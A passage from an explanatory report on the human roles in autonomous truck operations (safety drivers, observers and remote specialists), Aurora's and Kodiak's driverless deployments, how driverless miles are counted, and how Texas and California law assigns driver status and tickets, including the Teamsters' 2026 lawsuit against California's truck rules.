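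Developers can also use cameras to try to keep a lone operator attentive. Modern driver-monitoring systems track the eyes or face and sound an alert when the driver looks away for too long or appears drowsy. Uber adopted such a system after the crash, and the NTSB judged that the camera and the second operator together began to address the company's oversight problems.

A camera that only records does much less. The Google employees knew they were being filmed and still fell asleep, and Uber's camera filmed the operator looking down throughout the trip, but no one stopped her. In the experiments on paired watchers, the expectation of individual feedback made the difference, which suggests that how recordings are used matters as much as having them. An immediate alert also reaches the driver while she can still act.

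Alerts also have limits. A camera can confirm that the driver's eyes are on the road, but she may be looking at a hazard without understanding that she needs to act. Favaro told Axios in *Smart cars' biggest safety risk?* (2022) that driver-monitoring cameras help but that technology alone is not the solution. The framework that Favaro and colleagues proposed has 20 countermeasures, including training, fatigue reporting, live vigilance checks, ways of keeping the person engaged and flexible scheduling. It covers Waymo's cars, though the company said its truck testing had adopted many of the same methods.

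Strict surveillance may also backfire. *Notes on Uber's "Please take us back" safety plan*, a commentary on Uber's proposals for returning to the road, argues that nobody can pay constant attention and that employees who fear the camera may look for ways around it. It suggests letting drivers take brief "eye breaks" at safe moments, after warning the person in the other seat to keep watch. This is a sensible way to use a second person, but a lone driver has nobody to keep watch during a break.

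Before the crash, Uber allowed up to 10 hours of driving and required a break after four and a half. Afterwards it allowed four hours in the driver's seat per shift, with a break after two. The Google sessions and the research on vigilance give some support for shorter stints. But the Tempe operator had been at the wheel for only about 45 minutes and was not tired, so the new limits would not have changed anything that night.

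Employers also can't rely on drivers to say when they need a rest. A month before the crash, Uber reminded supervisors that operators who felt fatigued should be free to go home without penalty. But Favaro and colleagues point out that vigilance can fall well before a person feels sleepy, and that monotonous work can tire someone who has slept well. Mandatory scheduled breaks avoid this problem.

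A lone safety driver has to park to rest from watching, while two people who can both drive could trade seats after a brief stop. Uber's mission specialists all had to pass a driving test, so they could in principle rotate this way. Truck crews often can't, because the technician may not have a commercial driver's license. Rotation would require two licensed drivers in the cab, which costs the developer more than one driver and an engineer who was coming along anyway.

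### The case for a lone operator

The simplest argument for having one person in the cab is that it costs less. Uber told investigators that it moved to single operators to put more test vehicles on the road. Its Tempe center had 254 operators for 40 cars, so staffing was a large part of the operation. A developer might use the savings to collect more data or pay for better supervision. But removing the second person does not make the remaining one more attentive, and running more vehicles means more miles that someone has to monitor.

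A stronger argument against a second person is that conversation can distract the driver. But silence has drawbacks too. Researchers have tried conversation as a treatment for the fatigue of watching automation, and *Small Talk, Big Impact?* (2025) studied an AI voice assistant built for that purpose. Short calls about traffic, unlike chat about the weekend, also direct the driver's attention to the road. And when Uber removed the second person, it added a tablet that the driver sometimes had to look at and touch. Any developer that leaves a safety driver alone has to make sure that the second person's work is no longer needed or is done outside the cab.

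The experiments on social loafing support the worry that two people will each rely on the other, and they give good reason to doubt that a second person automatically makes a test safer. But the pairs as a whole did about as well as the people working alone, and did better once each member expected individual feedback, so the experiments don't show that one person is better. A developer could respond to this evidence by giving each crew member a separate duty and reviewing how each performs it.

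These comparisons come from a simulated control room. Measuring the difference between one-person and two-person truck crews would require comparing them on the same routes with the same software, which neither the NTSB nor the experimenters did. After interviewing developers in 2020, Park made the reasonable but untested judgment that two well-trained people made a repeat of the Uber crash seem remote, though not impossible.

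The best argument for one person is that the software has improved. In a hypothetical case, a prototype makes 100 dangerous errors in a million miles and its driver misses 10% of them, so ten get past her. If the software improves until it makes only 10 such errors over the same distance, but the driver grows so complacent that she misses half, five get past her. The truck is safer overall even though she watches much less well. A developer could therefore be right to worry less about the crew as its system matures.

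They also show how little the operator contributes by then. She catches five errors with the second version, down from 90 with the first. Adding a colleague could prevent at most five more in a million miles, so a developer may decide to spend the money on better software or backup brakes instead. But the argument depends on knowing the software's error rate. In Tempe, Uber's cars had driven the same route about 50,000 times before one of them encountered a woman with a bicycle in a place where the software did not account for people crossing.

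## Observers in the driver's seat and trucks with no one on board

If better software leaves the person in the cab with less to do, a developer eventually has to decide whether that person can stop watching. Aurora decided in the spring of 2025 that they could, but it then ran trucks with someone in the driver's seat for more than a year because the trucks' manufacturer had asked it to.

### From the back of the cab to the front

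On May 1, 2025, Aurora announced that it had begun hauling freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody at the wheel. Trucking Dive named Uber Freight and Hirschbach Motor Lines as Aurora's partners. The first run was on April 27, according to Axios' *Aurora's driverless trucks have a human observer behind the wheel again*.

Aurora's system could not yet handle bad weather, so when the company expected some, it sent an observer to ride in the back, Axios reported. If the weather turned, the truck would pull onto the shoulder by itself, and the observer could then switch it to manual mode and finish the trip. The observer might therefore drive, but only after the truck had pulled over.

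The trucks were Peterbilts, made by PACCAR, but the logo was missing from Aurora's launch photographs. On May 14 Bleecker Street Research, a short seller (an investor that profits when a share price falls), alleged in a report that Aurora had launched without PACCAR's permission and that PACCAR thought the technology needed more time. Aurora declined to comment, according to Insurance Journal.

Two days later Urmson announced that the observer would move to the driver's seat. He wrote that PACCAR had asked for a person there "because of certain prototype parts in their base vehicle platform". The platform is presumably the truck itself, without the sensors and computers that Aurora adds. He didn't name the parts, and PACCAR declined to comment. An Aurora spokesperson said in Heavy Duty Trucking's *Why Aurora Put Drivers Back Behind the Wheel of Its Autonomous Trucks* (2025) that the move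 had nothing to do with safety concerns or newly discovered technical issues. That is hard to reconcile with a request about prototype parts, unless the spokesperson meant only that Aurora had no such concerns.

Aurora kept expanding with the observer in the driver's seat. It had three trucks on the route in July 2025, as Urmson said on the *AUR Q2 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), and ten by December.

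Late that year, a reporter rode south from Dallas with one of the observers, A.J. Jenkins, for NPR's *Will technology provide a boost to truck drivers*. Jenkins kept his hands loosely in his lap and at one point tucked them behind his head. The cab had no screen to show what the truck was about to do, so he gave the reporter his best guesses. When the truck slowed, for example, he thought it was letting a car merge.

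Jenkins had once been the safety driver in one of Aurora's two-person crews, keeping his hands just off the wheel. Early versions of the system weaved within the lane, and he worried that other drivers would think he was a rookie.

### A different truck, with an empty seat

PACCAR has not publicly dropped its request. Aurora removed the observer by buying trucks from another manufacturer, International, and hiring the engineering company Roush to fit them with its hardware and backup systems. Aurora's *First Quarter 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026), dated May 6, still described running the new fleet without the observer as a plan.

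Aurora announced the International trucks on July 22, 2026. FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* reported that Aurora had first completed a safety case for the new truck and hardware. A week after the announcement, Aurora (2026) told investors that the trucks were running with no one behind the wheel, including on sand hauls along Interstate 20 between Midland and Monahans in West Texas.

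The change affected only a few trucks at first. Urmson said in Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026) that "a handful" of the 25 trucks Aurora was operating in late July were Internationals. He expected 20 to 25 of them by the end of September and a couple of hundred by the end of the year. PACCAR's chief executive, Preston Feight, said the same week that his company did not yet plan to remove drivers from its autonomous trucks.

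Volvo's trucks, which also use Aurora's system, still have safety drivers. FreightWaves' *Volvo Autonomous Solutions to remove safety drivers in Q1 2027* gives the first quarter of 2027 as the target for removing them. So in the summer of 2026, Aurora's system was driving some trucks between Dallas and Houston with a safety driver in the driver's seat and others with the seat empty, depending on who had built the truck.

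Even on the International trucks, someone may be in the cab when the driver's seat is empty, because one of Aurora's roadside-assistance workers rides in the back on some trips.

### What the observer was able and expected to do

Reporters described the person in the Peterbilts' driver's seat in conflicting ways. Tech.co's *Driverless Truck Company Aurora Adds Humans to Driver Seats*, like Insurance Journal, described someone who could "jump in if anything goes wrong". Futurism called the person a "human supervisor". FreightWaves' *Aurora keeps person in the driver's seat for driverless hauls*, however, called the humans "window dressing".

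Aurora's spokesperson complained to Heavy Duty Trucking that the media were confusing observers with drivers. According to the spokesperson, observers had no say in whether the truck pulled over, did not take over while the system was driving, and could sit in any seat.

An observer would have needed a CDL to drive the truck away from the shoulder by hand and finish the trip. Jenkins was a longtime trucker who had taught people studying for their CDLs. Neither Urmson's post nor the spokesperson's statement mentions a license, so Aurora may not have required every observer to have one.

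The wheel and pedals worked in manual mode, but it is less clear whether they would have overridden the system while it was driving, as they do in Torc's test trucks. The spokesperson said observers had no "influence over the truck while it's hauling commercial loads", which could describe either their instructions or the controls. It probably describes their instructions. A brake pedal that did nothing when a trucker pressed it would be a strange design, and PACCAR would have had little reason to care which seat the person was in if the controls had no effect.

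Aurora did expect observers to pay some attention. Lockridge, an editor at Heavy Duty Trucking, described the role as monitoring the trip and helping with breakdowns, and Jenkins watched closely enough to explain what the truck did. But an observer monitoring a trip has no duty to catch the system's mistakes, while a safety driver at Kodiak or Torc could not ride with his hands behind his head.

The company told NPR that no human had intervened in more than 100,000 miles. This is encouraging but limited evidence about the software, since a truck that needed help once every 33,000 miles on average would still have about a 5% chance of going 100,000 miles without needing any. It is weaker evidence about the observer's job, because the record would probably look the same whether her employer had told her never to intervene or she was attentively supervising a system that rarely errs.

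### A test based on the safety case

A better way to tell an observer from a safety driver is to check whether the developer's safety case depends on the person taking any action. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a truck is safe enough for a stated use. It might start with the claim that the truck is acceptably safe on Interstate 45 in daylight, break that into claims about particular hazards, and support each one with tests or analysis.

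One such hazard is a stopped car that the software fails to recognize. If the developer relies on a trained person to see the car and brake, that person is part of the safety system, because without her the developer has no answer to the hazard. She is therefore a safety driver, whatever her job title.

Aurora's case is different because its safety argument does not depend on the observer. Urmson wrote that the safety case, which covered nearly 10,000 requirements and 2.7 million tests, did not need anyone in the driver's seat. A chief executive would be expected to write that, but Aurora had also acted on it. Its trucks had driven more than 6,000 miles with that seat empty before PACCAR's request took effect.

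PACCAR's request complicates this. A person whose only job is to help after the truck has stopped can do it from the back, where observers were already riding. The driver's seat mainly adds a wheel and pedals within reach. PACCAR may have wanted somebody who could act if a prototype part failed, and Trucking Dive later described the request as one for human oversight or an observer. PACCAR could also have been concerned about legal exposure or how an empty seat behind a Peterbilt logo would look.

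If PACCAR did want a safeguard, the same person was an observer in Aurora's safety case and close to a safety driver in PACCAR's. This would have been a poor arrangement, because PACCAR would have been relying on someone whose employer had told her to leave the driving alone and who had no duty to watch for the failure that worried PACCAR.

When the cab is empty, the safety case can't depend on anyone on board, though it might still depend on people elsewhere. Aurora's roadside worker doesn't change this, because she rides in the back and doesn't supervise anything.

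The test is hard to apply in practice because outsiders seldom see a whole safety case. Aurora says that the safety consultancy Edge Case reviewed its case and found it "well-structured" and "actively maintained". That praises how Aurora built the argument but doesn't show what role a person plays in it. A rougher check is whether the company would send the same truck down the same road if the person were absent. Aurora would have done so in early May 2025. By June it presumably would not, because of its promise to PACCAR, even though nothing in its own safety case had changed.

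This account could be criticized as too neat. If the truck were heading for a stopped car and the observer, a trucker with decades of experience, could see it, people would surely expect her to brake and be appalled if she did nothing.

People would expect an observer to brake if she noticed a danger, and she probably should, but she has no obligation to keep watching for one. Similarly, airline passengers expect a doctor on board to help when somebody collapses, but the airline doesn't plan on a doctor being there, and no one blames the doctor for sleeping through the flight. Even people who are paid to watch for danger lose concentration, so a safety case that relied on an observer to brake would depend on her happening to notice the danger.

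The reply is stronger as a point about evidence. If Jenkins would have braked in an emergency, his trips were a slightly easier test of the system than trips with nobody on board. So a company that cites his miles as proof of what an empty truck can do should say that he was in the seat.

### What counts as a driverless mile

Aurora counts a mile as driverless when nobody on board has a role in the driving, which is consistent with SAE International's use of the word. It reports revenue from "driverless" loads and from "vehicle operator supervised" loads, and a trip with an observer belongs with the driverless ones. Its running total of driverless miles therefore doesn't separate trips with an observer in the driver's seat from trips with no one on board.

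The totals below come from Urmson's post, Aurora's *Second Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025) and *Fourth Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026), and the company's letter and earnings call from the following spring and summer.

| Date | Driverless miles since launch | In the driver's seat |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-May 2025 | More than 6,000 | No one, with an observer in the back on some trips |
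| End of June 2025 | More than 20,000 | An observer, since mid-May |
| January 2026 | More than 250,000 | An observer |
| April 2026 | More than 370,000 | An observer |
| End of June 2026 | Nearly 440,000 | Probably still an observer on most trips, since Aurora announced the International trucks in July |

If Aurora honored PACCAR's request on every trip, a person was in the driver's seat for about 98% of the first 370,000 driverless miles. The company didn't hide this, and in its 2026 letters it anticipates driverless operations "without a partner-requested observer". It needs that qualifier because it counts trips with an observer as driverless, while most readers take the word to mean that no one is in the driver's seat.

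Driverless miles are also a small share of the miles Aurora's trucks drive. By the end of April 2026, the trucks had covered more than 5.3 million commercial miles, and the driverless total equaled about 7% of that. Mogg (2026), in *Texas Roads Have Become The Testing Ground For Driverless Semi Trucks*, reports that Aurora had driven more than half a million miles "in autonomous mode" by September. The size of that figure suggests that it counts only driverless miles and leaves out supervised ones.

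Aurora reports no collisions "attributed" to the Aurora Driver, which is its name for the automated system, not a person. This claim does not rule out collisions that Aurora blames on somebody else.

Kodiak reports its driverless operation in hours and had more than 40,000 paid hours by June 2026, according to Mogg. That would be 400,000 miles at an average of 10 miles an hour and 2.4 million at 60, so the figure can't be compared with Aurora's without knowing how fast the trucks went and how long they stood still. Neither company's headline number separates trucks with an empty driver's seat from trucks with someone in it.

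### Who was on board in late 2026

Aurora and Kodiak each run some trucks with no one behind the wheel and others with someone there. The table lists each developer's most recent known arrangement.

| Developer | Where | In the cab |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora, International trucks | Dallas–Houston and Midland–Monahans, from July 2026 | No one in front; a roadside worker in the back on some trips |
| Volvo, with Aurora's system | Dallas–Houston, from mid-2026 | Safety driver, until a planned removal in early 2027 |
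| Kodiak | Permian Basin, West Texas | No one behind the wheel on some trucks |
| Kodiak | Dallas–Houston, from April 2026 | "Safety observer", with removal planned by the end of 2026 |
| Kodiak | Dallas–Laredo, and Fresno–Los Angeles from September 2026 | Safety driver |
| Waabi | Texas highways | Two people during supervised testing, under its March 2026 plan |
| Torc | Public-road tests | Safety driver, sometimes with others, under its published plans |
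| Bot Auto | Texas highways | Unclear; its plan includes a mode with a safety driver |
| Plus | Closed track in Ohio, April 2025 | No one |

Kodiak hauls freight in the Permian Basin, an oil-producing region, and Mogg reports that some of its trucks there have nobody at the wheel. Aurora told shareholders in February 2026 that it was the only company with driverless heavy trucks in commercial service on US public highways and roads. If that was right, Kodiak's driverless runs at the time were on private roads, which have far less traffic. But Aurora competes with Kodiak, and its own trucks had observers in the driver's seat when it made the claim.

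Kodiak has yet to send a truck down its Dallas–Houston route without a "safety observer", so the observer fails the sick-day check. This person is in effect a safety driver, as the company's reports of trips without a takeover already suggested. Carrier Atlas uses the plainer term "safety driver" on its Dallas–Laredo route with Charger Logistics, and Heavy Duty Trucking uses it for the produce runs between Fresno and Los Angeles.

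Mogg lists Bot Auto and Waabi among the companies with trucks on Texas interstates but doesn't describe their crews. Waabi's written plan calls for two people during supervised testing but doesn't rule out other modes. Torc had not yet launched without a safety driver and aimed to do so in 2027.

Plus tested its truck "with literally nobody in the truck" in April 2025, its engineer Tim Daly said in Heavy Duty Trucking's *Plus Touts Driverless Safety Maneuver Testing Milestone* (2025). The truck ran on a 7.5-mile closed course without remote intervention. It pulled over, stopped in its lane and went through construction zones while the engineers simulated failures. A closed course is a sensible place for a first test, but it doesn't expose the truck to distracted, speeding drivers. Plus was also testing on public roads in Texas and Sweden at the time, but the April result doesn't show that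 it was ready to do so with an empty cab.

### What replaces the person

When something goes wrong in a truck with no one on board, the system first has to bring the truck to a safe stop. At Plus, a separate fallback system looks for problems such as a failed sensor, a software fault or a closed road. Once it has confirmed one, it makes the truck pull over or come to a slow stop in its lane. Aurora's trucks also pull over by themselves and can set off again without help if the problem passes.

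In 2025, bad weather limited Aurora's driverless operations in Texas about 40% of the time, which helps explain why it was worth having someone aboard who could drive the truck off the shoulder. By February 2026 Aurora had approved its system for rain, fog and heavy wind, which left its trucks fewer reasons to stop, and it was preparing to add more severe rain.

A truck that is still working but can't resolve a situation on the road can request advice from a person. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) gives the fullest account of how Aurora does this. Interiano, who handles the company's government relations, was answering questions that Senator Edward Markey had sent to seven developers. When a truck meets something like an unusual road closure, it sends a request to a specialist in Coppell, Texas, or in Pittsburgh. The specialist offers information or a suggestion,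 and the system acts on it only if it can find a safe way to do so. Nobody can steer or brake the truck remotely. If no one answers, the truck must still stay safe, for instance by pulling off the freeway.

On this account, Aurora's safety case doesn't depend on the specialist answering in time, but it may depend somewhat on the advice being good. The system requests help when it can't fully interpret a scene, and it must use that same incomplete interpretation to judge whether the suggestion is safe. A specialist who misreads the camera images could make things worse.

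The letter omits the facts needed to judge how much this matters. Markey asked how often trucks call for help, and Interiano replied that the frequency varies. Markey also asked for details of any crash or near miss in which remote assistance played a part. Interiano repeated that specialists don't drive, but didn't list any events or say that there were none.

The specialists need an ordinary driver's license and at least five years of driving history, and some of them used to operate Aurora's trucks. They work 12-hour shifts, three times as long as Uber let its operators spend in the driver's seat after the Tempe crash. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a specialist waits for requests instead of watching a road continuously. Still, a specialist who gets a request at four in the morning has to make sense of an unfamiliar scene quickly. The Office of Senator Markey argued in its report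 on the replies that a vehicle with no safety driver needs far stricter safeguards for remote assistance than one with a human backup. That seems right, since nobody is in the cab to notice if the advice is wrong.

Some of a trucker's work has to be done by hand. If a tire blows out on a truck with no one on board, Aurora sends an employee to it. In July 2026 the company was arranging for ordinary breakdown services to take on some of this work later in the year. It was also trying out refueling, with truck-stop staff working the pump and the system driving the truck in and out of the fuel island. It had begun testing trucks at weigh stations, but with a person supervising.

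The wait for help depends on the length of the route. Midland to Monahans is about 60 miles, so a technician based at either end could reach a stranded truck within an hour. Fort Worth to El Paso is about 600 miles, and a technician starting from either end could need more than four hours to reach a truck near the middle. An Aurora spokeswoman told Transport Topics that the roadside specialist in the back seat is there for the longer routes, and the longer wait for help is probably the reason.

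## Who counts as the driver under state law

In Texas, the automated system is legally the operator of a self-driving truck whenever the system is on, and a ticket for an illegal lane change normally goes to a company, no matter who is in the cab. California also sends its notice of a violation to a company, but during testing the person in the driver's seat has a separate legal role, with a duty to watch the road.

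### Texas: the system is the operator

In 2017, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2205* made the owner of an automated driving system the vehicle's operator "solely" for judging whether the vehicle had obeyed traffic law. This applied even when the owner was nowhere near the vehicle. The system itself counted as licensed to drive.

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807* replaced that rule in 2025, making the system itself the operator while it is on. Because software can't pay a fine, police must issue any ticket to the truck's owner, or to the authorization holder if the truck is running under a state authorization. The operator rule has moved from section 545.453 of the Transportation Code to section 545.454, as Counsel Stack's *§ 545.454 — Vehicle Operators* (2026) shows. The new version drops the word "solely", so the system may be the operator for other purposes too.

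When the system is on, it is the operator even if a person is in the cab. If the truck tailgates a car on Interstate 45, the ticket goes to the owner or authorization holder, whether a safety driver, an observer or nobody is in the driver's seat. State law doesn't require the person in the seat to have a license while the system is on, although federal rules may. If a safety driver switches the system off and then tailgates the car, she is driving in the ordinary sense and gets the ticket.

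Who gets the ticket is harder to determine when a violation continues through a takeover. If the truck is speeding when the safety driver takes the wheel, and she needs a few seconds to slow it down, first the system and then the driver will have operated it above the limit. The act has no special rule for this, but it requires a recording device on every automated vehicle, and the data may show whether the system or the driver was in control at each moment.

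A person's presence matters more in deciding whether the company needs permission to operate. Under the 2025 act, a company may not haul freight "without a human driver" unless it has an authorization from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles and has given the state police a plan for emergencies. Breaking this rule is a misdemeanor, and each day counts as a separate offense.

The Texas Legislature defined a human driver as someone in the vehicle "who controls all or part of the dynamic driving task". An observer controls none of it, so a truck with an observer in the driver's seat has no human driver and needs the same authorization as one with nobody inside. Aurora's Peterbilts, which have someone in the driver's seat, therefore have the same legal status as its International trucks, which have no one there.

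A safety driver's status is less certain. The act's definition of the driving task includes watching the road, which she does for the whole trip. But "controls" is an odd verb for watching, and on a stricter reading she becomes a human driver only when she takes the wheel. The broader reading, under which watching is enough, probably fits the act's purpose better, because the authorization scheme seems aimed at trucks with nobody aboard who is responsible for the driving. Awkwardly, though, that reading could also make a human driver of a technician who watches the road from the right-hand seat, even without a steering wheel.

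The City of Austin asked the state whether companies new to Texas needed authorization before they tested and mapped there. In its *Adoption of New Chapter 220. Automated Motor Vehicles* (2025), the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles replied that the statute already covered the point and that the answer depended on the facts. A cautious company could apply anyway, because the application is not demanding. The company states that its trucks can obey traffic law, can reach a minimal risk condition after a failure, and have the required recorder, registration and insurance. If the paperwork is complete, the department must approve the application, and the authorization never expires. The state does not require a minimum test mileage or a safety case.

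The City of Dallas wanted applicants to submit their crash histories, but the department answered that the statute didn't allow it to ask for them. The department's main power is to restrict or suspend a company's authorization if its truck is unsafe and has caused serious injury, or is likely to, but it must first give the company time to fix the problem. Cities can't impose their own rules on how these trucks operate.

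The act became law on September 1, 2025, but companies did not have to comply until May 28, 2026 at the earliest, depending on when the state's Public Safety Commission put its own rules into force. Aurora had been running what it calls driverless trucks for more than a year before Texas required permission to do so.

### California: driver, test driver and passenger

California regulates the same arrangements through rules its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted in April 2026. The definitions in the DMV's *Order to Adopt* classify people in the cab by where they sit, whether the system is on and what their employer expects of them.

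Only someone in physical control while the system is off counts as a driver. A test driver supervises from the driver's seat and remains a test driver whether the system is on or off. She needs the right class of license and must be able to take over immediately. A passenger has no role in operating the vehicle while the system is on, so she neither switches the system on nor monitors the vehicle.

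If the woman on the Dallas–Houston run had made her three trips in California, she would be a driver on Monday and a test driver on Tuesday. If she grabbed the wheel on Tuesday, she would then be both a driver and a test driver.

On Wednesday, as an observer, she is not a test driver, because nobody expects her to supervise the system. She could be a passenger, even in the driver's seat, but only if she does not monitor the truck. Aurora's observers, as Lockridge describes them, don't quite fit that category, because they monitored the trip and helped with breakdowns. The rules have no separate category for someone who monitors the truck but has no duty to intervene.

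Under California's testing rules, the software technician isn't a passenger, because she monitors the system's perception and planning. She also isn't a test driver, because she doesn't sit in the driver's seat, which the rules define as any position from which a person can perform the dynamic driving task. That definition depends on the controls, not the side of the cab. If a developer gave its technician a second steering wheel and pedals, as in some driving-school cars, the truck would arguably have two driver's seats. The rules require a test driver but no technician, so a lone safety driver is legal in California.

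The lack of a category for observers has limited practical effect because the permits determine what a company may do. An ordinary testing permit requires a test driver to supervise from the driver's seat, so putting an observer there instead would break the rule. To copy Aurora's 2025 arrangement in California, a company would need the permit for testing without a driver, just as it needs an authorization in Texas. Both states thus treat a truck with a non-driving observer in the driver's seat much as they treat one with that seat empty.

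California also sets standards for test drivers, while Texas leaves them to the company. In California, test drivers can have no more than one violation point on their license, no at-fault crash that injured or killed someone, and no conviction for drunk or drugged driving in the past ten years. Their employer must train them to recover from hazardous situations and must match their experience to the maturity of the system.

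### Who gets the ticket

A California officer who sees a truck break a traffic law in autonomous mode can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer. The term "manufacturer" includes a company that installs automated driving technology in someone else's vehicle, so Kodiak would receive the notice if it fitted its system to another company's truck.

In Texas, the ticket can go to a company other than the developer. A trucking firm that buys a self-driving truck and runs it with a safety driver may need no authorization, in which case the ticket goes to the firm as the owner. The police might never tell the developer that its software made a mistake. California's approach seems better for correcting faults, because the notice goes to someone who can change the software.

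| Person | Texas | California, during testing | Who receives the ticket or notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety driver, system on | Not the operator; probably a "human driver" | Test driver | Texas: owner or authorization holder. California: manufacturer |
| Technician, system on | Not the operator; probably not a human driver | No category | Same |
| Observer in the driver's seat, system on | Neither operator nor human driver | Passenger if she monitors nothing; otherwise no category | Same |
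| Safety driver who has taken over | Human driver and, in the ordinary sense, operator | Driver and test driver | The safety driver |

While the system is on, the notice goes to the manufacturer, but under California's rules the test driver also "shall obey" the traffic laws in both modes, except when safety requires otherwise. With the system on, she can obey a speed limit only by watching the speed and intervening.

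The duty is one of the conditions a manufacturer must meet before it may test, so a test driver who lets the truck speed puts her employer in breach of those conditions. The rules are less clear about whether an officer could also ticket her. The notice seems to exist so that officers don't have to ticket a person for something the software did, but the DMV's definition of it doesn't expressly rule out a ticket for the test driver as well.

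### From a test driver to an empty seat

Until April 28, 2026, California banned testing autonomous vehicles weighing more than 10,000 pounds. According to *Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026), it was the only state to prohibit large self-driving vehicles, partly because unions had long objected that the vehicles would eliminate jobs. The rules that replaced the ban let truck developers move toward an empty cab in three stages.

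A developer starts with a permit for testing with a test driver. To get it, the developer must have tested its trucks under controlled conditions that resemble the roads it wants to use, and must show that it could pay $5 million in damages. It must also describe its safety case to the DMV, even though a person will supervise every mile.

To test without a driver, the developer needs 500,000 autonomous miles on public roads under the first permit, ten times the requirement for a car. Up to 400,000 of those miles can come from other states if the developer gives California its records of system failures, collisions and hard braking from those miles. At least 100,000 must be in California, in the conditions where the truck will later run with no one in the driver's seat.

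The last stage is deployment, or ordinary commercial service. Overdrive's *Teamsters vow fight after California clears road for autonomous trucks* reported that truck developers must complete 500,000 miles at each phase of testing, so a company would need a million miles, half of them without a test driver, before it could apply to deploy.

These numbers are large for a new entrant but not for an established one. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Hauls Produce in California Autonomous Truck Pilot* (2026) describes Kodiak's runs between Fresno and Los Angeles, which are about 220 miles each way. Five trucks each making one round trip a day could cover 100,000 miles in under seven weeks. Aurora's trucks had driven 5.3 million commercial miles by April 2026, mostly with people supervising. Its miles with an observer at the wheel probably wouldn't count toward the first 500,000, because the rule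 calls for a test driver.

The mileage requirement also provides only limited evidence of safety. If a truck went 500,000 miles without a certain kind of crash, a statistician could be 95% confident only that such crashes happen less than about once every 167,000 miles. Fatal truck crashes are far rarer than that, so a system could pass this test and still be much more dangerous than a human driver. The rest of the evidence has to come from the safety case and the failure reports.

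The rules at every stage bar autonomous trucks from carrying oversize loads, bulk liquids that need a tanker endorsement, or a household's belongings during a move. The trucks also have to stay off local roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, unless the road is on a direct route between places such as depots, warehouses and fueling stations.

In August 2026 the California DMV issued its first truck permits, to Aurora and Kodiak. Popa reported in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (2026) that both permits require a safety driver behind the wheel and that Kodiak had a handful of trucks running, mostly around its Mountain View office. Don Burnette, Kodiak's chief executive, called the rules "a major unlock for freight innovation" in Lockridge's *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules* (2026).

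### Bills, a lawsuit and a new governor

California legislators have twice voted to permanently require a trained human safety operator in autonomous vehicles weighing 10,001 pounds or more, through AB 316 in 2023 and AB 2286 in 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both bills, saying the DMV already had the authority to write suitable rules. Assembly member Cecilia Aguiar-Curry, who had sponsored both, then introduced AB 33, which concerned deliveries by autonomous vehicles. Massachusetts lawmakers have also considered requiring a human operator.

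Under Governor Newsom, California's DMV wrote rules that at first require a person in the driver's seat and later allow the seat to be empty. The Teamsters, the union that represents many truck drivers, objected both to the rules and to the DMV making the decision. The union's California leaders said in Used Car News' *Union Group Slams Truck Regulations* that a change this sweeping belonged in the legislature.

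They have a fair political point, since the legislature had voted the other way twice. But a governor's veto is also part of lawmaking, and in 2012 legislators had assigned the DMV to regulate autonomous vehicles.

Teamsters California sued the DMV in Alameda Superior Court on August 5, 2026, shortly before the first permits were issued. Its main claim is that the DMV should have published a detailed economic impact study, which California agencies must do before adopting a "major" regulation, one with at least $50 million in costs or benefits in its first year. The DMV put the cost of its rules at $5.8 million and skipped the study. The union estimates almost $288 million in direct costs, or almost $576 million with indirect costs included, as reported in Riquelmy's *Union sues California over plans to fast-track autonomous trucks*.

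The gap is wide because the union counts what trucking developers would spend to enter California, including money for buildings, trucks, test drivers and technicians. Even if its estimate of direct costs were five times too high, the correct figure would still exceed $50 million. If the court agrees that this spending counts, the DMV's position looks hard to defend. It is odd, though, that the union relies on the industry's investment, some of it in new jobs, to challenge rules it opposes on the grounds that they destroy jobs.

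The DMV took comments in spring 2025, revised its proposal and opened a second comment period from December 3 to 18, according to *DMV Opens 15-Day Public Comment Period on Autonomous Heavy- and Light-Duty Vehicles* (2025). The union also says the DMV kept the public in the dark, which is too strong if it means that people had no chance to comment. Its narrower complaint, that people had to comment without a proper economic study, is more convincing.

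Mark Dalton of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, conceded in *Teamsters built union on innovation but now they're suing to stop it* (2026) that the procedural complaint may have merit. He objected that the union wants the rules repealed and does not ask for the missing study. The union does want the judge to set the rules aside, but Riquelmy reported that it also wants them declared a major regulation, which would require the DMV to do the study.

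The court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026, and the election may matter more than the case. Xavier Becerra promised as a candidate to reverse the truck rules, according to Teamsters California (2026), and *It's official* (Kuang, 2026) reports that voters elected him governor on November 3. He takes office in January, but the DMV would normally need a new round of notice and comment to repeal the rules, so the trucks wouldn't have to leave the road immediately. If the union won in court, the DMV could do the study and adopt the same rules again, so the victory might only delay the trucks.

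### Should the law require a person on board?

Peter Finn, co-chair of Teamsters California, said that the dangers of robotaxis "scale up exponentially" in trucks that are up to 16 times heavier. A truck 16 times as heavy as a car has 16 times the kinetic energy at the same speed, and about 55 times as much if the truck is going 65 mph and the car 35. A truck crash can therefore be much more destructive, but this is equally true when a person is driving. The safety case for an operator depends on software and a person together crashing less often than the software alone.

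A person in the driver's seat almost certainly makes a truck with immature software safer, provided the person is watching. But the evidence on attention supports the usual objection that people watch badly when a system rarely fails. Merely requiring someone to be present would do little about this. A mandate would also need to give that person a duty to supervise, as California's definition of a test driver does, and probably limit their hours and check that they were paying attention.

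Another argument for a mandate is that developers save money by removing the person, so they have a reason to decide too early that the software is ready. In Texas a company makes that decision largely by itself and then files a form, while in California it needs half a million supervised miles and a permit from a department that has reviewed its safety case. The case for a permanent human operator is weaker in California, where the union is suing, than in Texas, because California already requires an operator during the period when one is likely to catch the most errors.

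Emergencies are a better argument for keeping someone on board permanently. A person in the cab can talk to police, put out warning devices and drive a stalled truck off the road. If a crash closes the highway, a California test driver must take the wheel and follow the officers' directions around it. If the truck has no driver, a remote worker must handle the detour, and the rules forbid choosing the new route using only an ordinary mapping app, which doesn't show which roads are legal for a heavy truck.

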